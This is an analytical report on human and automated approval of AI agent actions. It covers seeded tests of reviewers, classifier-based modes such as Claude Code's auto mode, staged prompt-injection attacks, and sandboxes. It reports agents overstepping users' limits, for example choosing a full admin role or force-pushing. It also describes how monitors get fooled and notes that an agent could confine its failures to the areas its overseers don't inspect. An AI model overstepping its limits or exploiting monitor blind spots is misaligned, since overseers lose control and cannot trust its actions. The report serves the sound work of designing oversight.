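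In *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues tested whether limiting clinicians to one open record reduces wrong-patient orders. They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians at a large New York health system to have either one record open at a time or up to four. The clinicians placed more than 12 million orders between October 2015 and April 2017. Wrong-patient orders occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 ordering sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it, so the limit made no detectable difference.

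Clinicians who could open four records completed 66% of their sessions with only one open, which weakens the trial because the limit could change little in those sessions. But in emergency departments, clinicians without the limit had several records open in about two thirds of sessions, and the error rates were still almost equal, at 157.8 with the limit and 161.3 without. The odds of an error in those departments could plausibly be anywhere from 17% lower to 20% higher with the limit, but the trial found no sign of the large benefit that experts had expected.

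Weatherford and colleagues report that limits of this kind also led to risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. The updated guide drops the recommendation. A rule that lets approvers open only one request at a time could be just as ineffective, even though it seems as sensible. It could even do harm if the approver needs to compare two requests to notice that both delete the same records.

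### How much should the screen show?

Seven items are a lot to read, and approvers may skip them all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that the full record of an agent's work is long, dense and scattered across many components, and that people rarely engage with every detail of an explanation. Showing approvers more could therefore leave them understanding less than a short, well-chosen list would.

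AWS recommends storing the full record where reviewers can open it and highlighting the key factors on the approval screen. This is sensible, but AWS offers no experiment to support it. The research cited here does not establish how many facts an approval screen should contain, or when adding another becomes harmful.

The limited evidence suggests that longer explanations are sometimes better. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less likely still when they saw the complete solution. It also describes an experiment in which people checked an AI's data analysis better when the software split the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit. In both cases the extra material gave people something they could check. A longer explanation that they had to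 take on trust might have had the opposite effect.

This suggests showing approvers the items that could change their decision. The number of recent customers belongs at the top of the deletion screen, while the agent's process number and the full log can stay behind a link. If an item has the same value on every request, such as "Environment: live" in a company whose agents only work on live systems, approvers will soon stop looking at it. The software could also move unusual values to the top, and give a missing backup more space than one made last night.

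The cost of reading also depends on how many requests get the full screen. If reading it takes two minutes, the four severe requests in the 200-request example would take eight minutes a day, but all 200 would take more than six and a half hours. At $60 an hour, each reading costs $2. For a severe request, with an expected loss of $10,000, the screen pays for itself if it raises the catch rate by 0.02 percentage points. For a moderate request, with an expected loss of $40, it has to raise the rate by five percentage points. A routine request has an expected loss of 50 cents, so even a screen that caught every error would cost four times as much as it saved.

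## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers are still reviewing?

An approval log may show signs that reviewers are clicking through requests without reading them, but most of those signs also have innocent explanations. To measure directly the share of bad requests that reviewers catch, an organisation has to plant known-bad requests in the queue.

### Signs in the approval log

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests tracking how long reviewers take, how often they disagree with the agent, and whether they look for more information when the stakes are higher. An organisation can also look at approval rates, later reversals, and whether a second reviewer agrees.

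| Signal | Worrying pattern | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | One reviewer approves far more than colleagues with similar requests | The colleagues reject too much |
| Time per decision | Complex requests take no longer than simple ones | The reviewer knows the system well |
| Details opened | The reviewer opens no more details for severe requests than for routine ones | The main screen already shows the decisive facts |
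| Rejections over a shift | They fall as the day goes on | The most dangerous requests came first |
| Later reversals | People often undo approved actions | Their plans changed |
| Agreement with a second reviewer | The second reviewer rejects what the first approved | The two have different standards |

An approval rate is hard to interpret when nobody knows how many requests are bad, but comparing reviewers avoids part of that problem. If software assigns requests at random, each reviewer should receive a similar share of bad ones. In the 200-request example, 1.2% of requests are bad, so a reviewer who decides 2,000 should see about 24 bad ones. A reviewer who rejected only two requests caught at most about 8% of the bad ones. Even without knowing the error rate, a manager would have reason to worry about that reviewer if each colleague had stopped 15 requests that turned out to be bad.

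Some decisions are too fast for the reviewer to have read the request. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 200-word screen takes 50 seconds, so someone who approves it in four seconds has had time to read only about 16 words. Less extreme times are ambiguous. The English mammogram readers got faster over a session without missing more cancers, and a reviewer who takes ten minutes may have left the screen open while doing something else.

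Opening the details doesn't prove that the reviewer read them either, and the signal becomes useless if the screen blocks approval until they are open.

Ranking the queue creates a similar problem when the organisation compares rejections across a shift. If the most dangerous requests come first, even a reviewer who stays equally careful all day will reject fewer later on. The organisation could put requests with similar risk scores in random order and compare rejection rates only among those, but it would need a lot of data. A perfect reviewer in the 200-request example would reject about 48 requests in 20 working days, too few to reveal a small change between mornings and afternoons.

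Later reversals are stronger evidence because somebody decided the action should not stand, but not every reversal corrects a mistake. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* reports that clinicians in one American health system placed 21.4 million orders in 2018 and retracted 1.8% of them within 30 minutes. It also cites an earlier study in which 66% of medication orders cancelled within 45 minutes were errors. To check a new measure, the researchers search the log every half hour for suspicious sequences and phone the clinician while the memory is fresh. An organisation could call its approvers in the same way after a quick reversal, although this would not reveal bad approvals that nobody noticed.

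Two reviewers can agree most of the time without reading anything. If each rejects 3% of requests at random, they will agree on 94%, because they both approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For these two reviewers, kappa would be about 0. The second reviewer should also have more time and decide without seeing the first one's answer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends using enough time and resources to establish the right answers to past cases, then comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

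The log may also show whether the agent's behaviour is making reviewers less careful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes checking whether an agent's explanations become more confident or easier to skim as signs of reviewer fatigue increase, but does not test the idea.

### How to run a seeded test

The most realistic seeds are adapted from real requests. An organisation can take a harmless request and change one decisive fact, or reuse a past mistake with new names. For example, a seed could ask to delete 3,000 "inactive suppliers" but select them by the date they joined. The supporting details must hold up when checked. If the screen quotes a manager's instruction, a reviewer who looks it up should find it. Otherwise, careful reviewers will recognise the test by the missing instruction rather than by the problem with the request. Since people disagree about risk, at least two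 experts should confirm beforehand that a well-informed reviewer would stop the request.

Approving a seed must never cause harm. The gate can keep a separate list of seeds and discard anything on it, whatever the reviewer decides. As a second safeguard, the seed's command can name a target that doesn't exist, so it would fail if the gate ran it by mistake. If the reviewer clicks "don't ask again" on a seed, the software should not create a standing approval. It should also keep the decision out of the agent's training data.

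A reviewer who catches a seed might reject it and then shut down the agent or call the security team, so someone on duty needs to know about the test and be able to call off the response.

Planted requests should arrive at random times so that reviewers can't predict them, but chance alone could put most of them in the morning. An organisation can divide the shift into thirds and plant the same number at random points in each, which lets it compare early and late catch rates. It also needs to plant requests of each class, because a reviewer who catches fake refunds may still miss a bad database deletion. Some planted requests should be unusual but harmless, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything that looks strange.

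When a reviewer misses a seed, the organisation should tell her promptly, because she will seldom learn of her mistakes on real requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests that a miss could trigger a break, a rotation to other work or retraining. The right response depends on the cause. Someone who misses seeds only late in the day may need shorter sessions. If nine out of ten reviewers miss the same seed, the screen is probably hiding the decisive fact, which retraining won't fix.

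A miss also casts doubt on the reviewer's recent approvals. A colleague should recheck the severe requests she has approved since her last catch, starting with those the organisation can still undo.

### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have used seeded tests on a much larger scale. Their X-ray machines can project a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. The security officer, or screener, presses a button when they suspect a threat, and the system reveals whether the threat was projected. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if the screener doesn't respond to a projected threat within a set time.

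The false threat covers part of a real bag, which could contain a real weapon, so a screener who catches the false one has to examine the image again without it. Likewise, if a seed temporarily replaces the text of a real request in an approval queue, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, someone still has to decide the real request, because the reviewer's answer applies only to the seed.

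In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined how many false threats it takes to distinguish good airport screeners from poor ones. They analysed nearly 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A system projected the threats onto 2.9% of bags, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

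Reliability is the share of the variance in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them instead of chance. Each screener had to see about 100 false threats before the scores reached a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a first impression, and this held only when the images were hard enough for screeners to miss more than 10% of them on average.

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting fake images. Buser and colleagues therefore compared screeners' scores on the false threats with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The scores predicted how screeners did in the covert tests. An earlier study described in the paper found weaker evidence, with a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

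The false threats are often unconvincing. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the object seemed to pass through something else in the bag, or because they thought no terrorist would leave a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for objects projected onto bags. Screeners at that airport caught 88% of false threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that such scores probably overstate how many real threats they would catch.

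The same is probably true of approval seeds that look artificial. An organisation can test its seeds by mixing old ones with real bad requests and asking reviewers to pick out the seeds. If reviewers do much better than chance, the organisation needs more realistic seeds.

American airports show how a testing programme can fail for administrative reasons. According to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, managers at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check screeners' scores every month and retrain anyone below a target. But some airports did not send complete results to the national database, which GAO says limited TSA's ability to improve training.

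GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared covert tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by headquarters staff, and concluded that TSA could not ensure the quality of the airport-run results. The public version omits the detection rates, so the size of any discrepancy is unknown. TSA's inspectors had also submitted nine security weaknesses for correction since 2015, and by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of them. An approval team should therefore have somebody outside the team run its covert tests, and give somebody a deadline for fixing any weaknesses the tests reveal.

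### How much can 30 seeds show?

Suppose a reviewer catches 24 of 30 seeds in a month. Her observed catch rate is 80%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives a range of true catch rates consistent with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In the formula, p is the observed rate (0.8), n is the number of seeds (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.766 ± 0.139, or roughly 63% to 90%. Adding seeds narrows this range slowly.

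| Seeds caught | Observed catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

Detecting a decline takes even more seeds, because the earlier and later rates are both uncertain. If a reviewer's true catch rate fell from 80% to 70%, comparing 30 seeds before with 30 after would have about a 14% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 300 seeds in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% with the same chance would take about 40 in each.

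Few queues can handle that many. In the 200-request example, only four severe requests arrive each day. Planting one severe seed a day would produce 30 in six weeks, but 300 would take more than a year. One seed a day would also make about one in five severe requests bad, instead of one in 50. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are common, so the seeds could raise the catch rate, and it could fall again if the organisation stopped planting them.

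Combining results from ten reviewers would provide 300 seeds in those six weeks. The organisation could then estimate the team's catch rate fairly well, but it would still know little about any one person. If the reliability figure from the airport study applied, the Spearman–Brown formula could estimate the reliability of a shorter or longer test:

new reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

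Here k is the new number of seeds divided by the old one. Going from 100 seeds to 30 makes k 0.3 and lowers the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.41, so chance would account for more than half of the variance between reviewers' scores. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 seeds, and reaching 0.9 about 390. These numbers are only a rough guide because approvers may differ from one another more or less than screeners do, but a manager should not discipline someone over a score based on 30 seeds.

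### Limits on a reviewer's load

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, risk level and period, but does not propose any numbers. The organisation would track how long requests wait, how many the reviewer approves per hour, how long each decision takes, and how many seeds the reviewer catches. If the load exceeds the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The paper also advises leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agents' work.

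EU rules allow airport security screeners to examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes without a break. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, describe this limit as a precaution without a clear empirical basis. They had screeners complete an hour-long baggage screening simulation, some with ten-minute breaks and some without. Performance did not fall in either group, although the breaks reduced distress.

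Real working conditions could give a different result, but few researchers have studied them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues searched a medical database and found 608 studies on declining vigilance, but only four that tested it in real-world work. One found that radar operators searching for submarines got worse after 30 minutes, while another found no decline among 16 operators.

An organisation could look for its own limit by comparing catch rates at, say, 25, 50 and 100 requests a day. The seeds would reveal a large drop, but a much smaller one could justify hiring another reviewer. In the 200-request example, each percentage point of catch rate on severe requests is worth $400 a day, so an extra reviewer who costs $480 a day would cover her cost by raising that rate by 1.2 points. That change is far too small for any practical number of seeds to detect. It therefore makes sense to set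 a low limit for severe requests without waiting for proof that a higher one does harm.

### Surveillance and gaming

Behavioural monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that employers could reuse the data it collects for purposes such as performance evaluation. A log that shows when a reviewer is tired also shows when she worked slowly or took a break. The organisation can reduce the problem by telling reviewers what it records, deleting individual data after a short period and reporting most results for the whole team. It can also tell reviewers that it runs seeded tests, but not when.

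The same paper mentions Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve it. If managers reward longer review times, reviewers can leave screens open. If managers count the details opened, reviewers can click every link, and if managers expect rejections, reviewers can reject a few harmless requests. These habits would improve the figures while wasting reviewers' time.

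Seeds are harder to fake, but reviewers can still game them. Reviewers may warn each other about a test, or learn that seeds always come from an agent with no history. At airports, a screener could learn to look for flaws in the projected image instead of weapons. The organisation should replace seeds often and compare the results with other evidence, such as an independent recheck of real approvals. Rewards and punishments make gaming more likely, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

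Managers should also check whether other incentives encourage hasty approval. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approval. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how many requests she clears has a reason to approve them quickly, whatever her seeded score.

### Requiring a second reviewer

For the most serious requests, an organisation can require two people to approve. If each has a catch rate of c and they miss requests independently, together they will catch

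1 − (1 − c)²

of bad requests. Two reviewers who each catch 50% would catch 75% between them. Two who each catch 17%, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, would catch 31%. For the four severe requests in the running example, that would reduce the remaining expected loss from $33,200 a day to about $27,600.

The reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent. If both see the same misleading description, both will miss the same requests. In the worst case, each catches the same 17% and the second reviewer adds nothing. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has approved a request may also look less carefully. The software should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided, and could show the second reviewer the facts in a different order.

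Two reviewers also reject more harmless requests than one. If each independently rejects 3% of these, together they will reject almost 6%. This increase is worth accepting for severe requests, but with 160 routine requests a day, a second reviewer would add about five needless rejections and double the work.

### What the law requires of a human check

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, an organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, may not act on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

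The rest of Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems in general, including many used for recruitment and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* objects that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do all this at each decision.

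These duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment moved the start date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that only deletes old log files would normally fall outside the high-risk category.

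Data-protection law already applies to some approvals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. Under guidance from European regulators, a company can't avoid this rule by adding a token human check. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. British law, as amended in 2025, explicitly treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement.

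A person's genuine final signature may not settle whether a decision was automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract.

A logged click is therefore not enough to show that a human check was meaningful. It shows that someone using a particular account approved a request at a particular time, but not that the person understood the request or was free to refuse it. The judge in the Cigna case made a similar point about a health plan. Signatures can be equally weak evidence. Staff at nine American airports had signed binders to confirm that they had read changes to screening procedures, but officers told GAO that this did not ensure they understood how to apply them.

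An organisation can make a better case that its human review is meaningful if it keeps a copy of what each reviewer saw and records their training, workload and authority to refuse. Evidence that reviewers sometimes reject or change requests also helps, as do the results of seeded tests. Neither the AI Act nor data-protection law sets a minimum catch rate, so no score guarantees compliance. But a company whose reviewers caught only five of 30 seeded requests would find it hard to make that case.

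## Should an automated check replace routine human approval?

If reviewers miss most seeded requests, an organisation could let software decide on routine actions instead. Several coding tools already do this. Before an action runs, a language model acting as a classifier compares it with the user's instructions and a list of dangers. The classifier blocks actions that look risky, and the tool asks the person only in some cases.

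### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of steps, in which the first one that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules come first. An allow rule lets a matching action run, a deny rule stops it, and an ask rule brings up a prompt.
2. Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, except for protected files such as its own settings.
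3. The classifier judges almost everything else, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first outputs yes or no without reasoning and blocks when in doubt. The second runs only if the first blocks, and it reasons at length before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' everyday work, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of misses from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

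The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which may contain an attacker's instructions. But without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

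Whether auto mode blocks an action depends largely on what the user asked for. When an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. A user can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite a shared history of the code, because the user hasn't named the branch.

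Users can also set limits in the conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check to find these limits, so one can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation. Shortening doesn't affect a deny rule.

After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. It resumes once the user approves the prompted action. The classifier is also designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

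The software has a separate rule for attempts to delete the home folder or other critical folders. In a terminal, it shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the deletion if she doesn't answer in time.

### The rollout, and similar modes in other tools

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan. By 10 July, all users could turn it on. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode.

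Auto mode has become the default more widely since October. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide based on the software as of 12 November, lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Automated scripts still start in manual mode, where the software denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for approval. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps on three plans.

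Other companies offer similar modes, described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* for the coding agent Codex, Cursor's *Run Modes* for its code editor, and Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for the editor VS Code.

| Tool | Does a new user start with the automated check? | What happens when the check refuses an action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Yes | Claude tries another way, and prompts return after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session |
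| Codex | No, as of spring 2026 | Codex tries a safer way or asks the user, and stops after 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
| Cursor | Yes, as the recommended default | The agent tries another way or asks the user |
| VS Code | No | The user decides |

On 22 May 2026, Cursor deprecated the mode that asked before every action. A week later, it introduced the automated check as its recommended default. The data company Snowflake still makes its version optional. According to Snowflake's *Permission modes*, the ordinary prompt returns if the classifier fails. Claude Code, by contrast, usually denies an action if it receives no verdict.

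These checks also differ in what they can examine. Codex's reviewer sees the results of earlier actions, but Claude Code's classifier does not. Cursor's can open the script that a command would run, so it can judge "python3 setup.py" by the script's contents, which a person reading only the prompt cannot do. But Anthropic found that its classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions.

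### Evidence from real sessions and staged attacks

Anthropic argues that auto mode should replace users' actual practice of approving nearly everything. Its main evidence is the tester experiment, in which the classifier stopped 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. It also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and a language model had graded. It reports serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

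The comparison covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would be no safer. If they flagged both kinds at the same rate, auto mode would be much safer.

Users also chose their own mode. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many engineers do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents simply because the work is more dangerous. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level, so this may not fully explain the difference. The grades could also be wrong, and Anthropic reports no comparison with human graders.

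Staged attacks avoid the problem of users choosing their mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the classifier using some of them, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If it had originally missed 12% of these unseen attacks as well, the new rate would be

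12% × 0.5 + 88% × 0.02 = 7.8%

which is close to the overall figure. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same kind. But Apollo designed the attacks to expose weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in everyday use.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks hidden in material that the agent reads, such as web pages. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without permission checks, so there were almost no successful attacks left for auto mode to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automated reviewer. Full access also removes Codex's other restrictions, so this large reduction can't all be attributed to the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

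OpenAI's own results are similar to Anthropic's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far and approved 99.1% of real actions that users had approved. The reviewer therefore rarely gets in users' way, but if users had approved something dangerous without reading it, the reviewer's approval would also count as a success.

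People did much better than Anthropic's testers in a small randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The 34 participants who approved actions manually let through 40.3% of those in which the agent overreached, so they stopped about 60%. Another 44 used an automatic mode that still prompted them about some actions, and they let through 46.1% of the overreaching actions they saw. The difference between the groups could be due to chance.

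Judging by the number of prompts, the automatic mode asked every user to approve all seven overreaching actions, so the failures at that stage were human errors. If the mode also filtered out harmless prompts, as such modes are meant to, seeing fewer prompts did not make users better at stopping the bad requests.

### What did people add to the classifier?

In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped 6 of the 116 it allowed. Together they stopped

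937 + 6 = 943

or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Human review added about half a percentage point.

The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, so these commands were apparently harder for people too. With so few cases, the testers' true catch rate on such commands could be from about 2% to 11%.

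This measures how much distracted people add when they read every request. Under a combined system, a reviewer might see only a few serious requests a day, with the facts needed to judge them. She could then catch a much larger share of what the classifier misses.

| Share of the 116 that a reviewer stops | Commands stopped in total | Combined catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as measured | 943 | 89.6% |
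| 50% | 995 | 94.5% |
| 80% | 1,030 | 97.8% |

There is some reason to expect an improvement. Anthropic examined the classifier's misses on the 52 real cases and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it took one user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to force-push. The user knows what she meant, whereas the testers had no project of their own and may have had little idea what the project's owner would have wanted.

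Anthropic also collected some of those 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action, so attentive people do stop some dangerous actions. It does not report how many of those denied actions the classifier missed. The 116 commands in the tester experiment may also have gotten through for other reasons.

The classifier allowed those 116 commands, so a tool that asks the user only after a block would never have asked about them. To put such misses in front of a person, the tool has to select commands for review by a criterion other than the classifier's verdict, and potential harm is the obvious candidate.

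Suppose an automated check screens the 200 requests in the running example and misses 11% of the bad ones in every class. About $4,570 of expected loss a day remains, $4,400 of it from the four severe requests. Having a person read those four costs $8, at $2 per full screen. She prevents $220 of loss if she stops 5% of the bad requests the check missed, and $2,200 if she stops 50%.

The case for human review is less clear-cut for the 36 moderate requests. Reading them all costs $72 a day, and the check's misses among them cost about $158, so a reviewer would have to stop about 45% of those misses to justify her time. Misses among the 160 routine requests cost less than $9 a day in total, so reading them would cost more than it saved even if the reviewer caught every miss.

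These figures hold only if the check catches real mistakes as reliably as it caught a clearly dangerous command in an experiment. At the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's 52 cases, the check alone would leave about $7,060, and reading the severe requests carefully would be worth even more.

### Why some developers prefer a sandbox

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published the day auto mode appeared, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) argued for sandboxes, restricted environments in which the operating system prevents programs from reaching files or network addresses outside fixed limits. He was unconvinced by any AI-based protection against hidden instructions because a language model's answers are "non-deterministic by nature", so the model may block an action once and allow it the next time.

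He described an attack that auto mode would let through. Its default rules allowed the agent to install the packages that a project lists. If the project doesn't fix the exact version of each package, the agent could install a version that an attacker has just tampered with. An attack of this kind had hit a package called LiteLLM that morning.

Willison wrote before Anthropic published its August results, but his objection holds even if a classifier has a good average catch rate. People's mistakes are scattered, but an attacker who finds wording that fools a classifier can try it on everyone who uses that classifier. Trębacz and colleagues found that Codex's reviewer could sometimes be misled into approving commands, and they do not expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees. Snowflake warns that its auto mode is not a security boundary, because the classifier's decisions are probabilistic.

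A sandbox has gaps too, because it can't separate good from bad uses of the access it grants. An agent allowed to write to a customer database may also be able to empty it. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can still delete the project folder. An agent can also leak data through a permitted website, and Cursor's default list includes github.com, where people publish files.

Anthropic objects that sandboxes need a lot of maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. Frustrated users may remove the limits altogether. Trębacz and colleagues found a rule that always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

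A developer can use both an automated check and human approval. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by Codex. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them without having to judge intentions, so they ran without review. An automated reviewer judged the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720.

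### Does automation erode the skills that oversight needs?

An organisation that automates routine approvals still depends on people for the serious ones, and those people may get worse at the job. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare failures she has to handle.

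The paper cites research linking prolonged use of AI to lost skills, weaker critical thinking and lower vigilance. Beginners may be worst off, because they may never learn the work well enough to judge it. The paper also warns that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those uninspected areas.

Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI to do the work, such as writing an essay. Removing permission prompts may make little difference to developers' skill at judging requests, since someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day gets little practice at it. To find out, researchers would have to follow developers with and without routine prompts for months and then test both groups with dangerous requests.

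The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Agents are also improving too fast for research on how people think to keep up. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, though they don't rule it out.

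Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree, but point out that using an explanation requires the critical thinking that reviewers are losing. A better interface also can't prevent fatigue during a long session, so employers have to change how they organise the work too.

The most ambitious objection is that well-trained AI systems will eventually need no oversight. According to the paper, this relies on progress nobody has demonstrated, and training on people's preferences may reward confident answers that discourage scrutiny.

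None of this justifies routine prompts. The paper's remedies include automated checks of anything that needs no judgement, and limits on what an agent may do alone, so that people can concentrate on decisions that need a person. It also recommends that people regularly do their own work without AI. For example, an engineer who approves deletions from a live database could plan and carry out one herself every few weeks.

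### How a combined design divides the work

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers rely on) themselves instead of relying on auto mode. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar division. Low-risk reads proceed but are logged, medium-risk operations need an automated check on the server, and the owner must approve external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft likewise argues that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people.

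A design that draws on these proposals could look like this:

| Kind of action | Who or what decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contained and easy to reverse | The sandbox's limits, with a record kept | Editing a separate copy of the code |
| Outside the sandbox, with limited possible harm | The automated check | Downloading a file from an unfamiliar site |
| Severe if wrong | The automated check, then a person | Deleting customer records |
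| Never acceptable | A fixed rule that blocks it | Sending passwords to an outside address |

The person should see severe requests even when the check approves them, because otherwise she can't catch the check's mistakes. The check can return most blocked actions to the agent with a reason, as Claude Code does, and call a person if the agent keeps getting blocked.

Some companies already divide the work in roughly this way, according to Vorwerck's interviews with three Anthropic customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use fixed rules to block the most dangerous commands. One Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but approves each comment himself when Claude reviews a colleague's code. A manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts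 show that the arrangement can work, but not how much harm it prevents.

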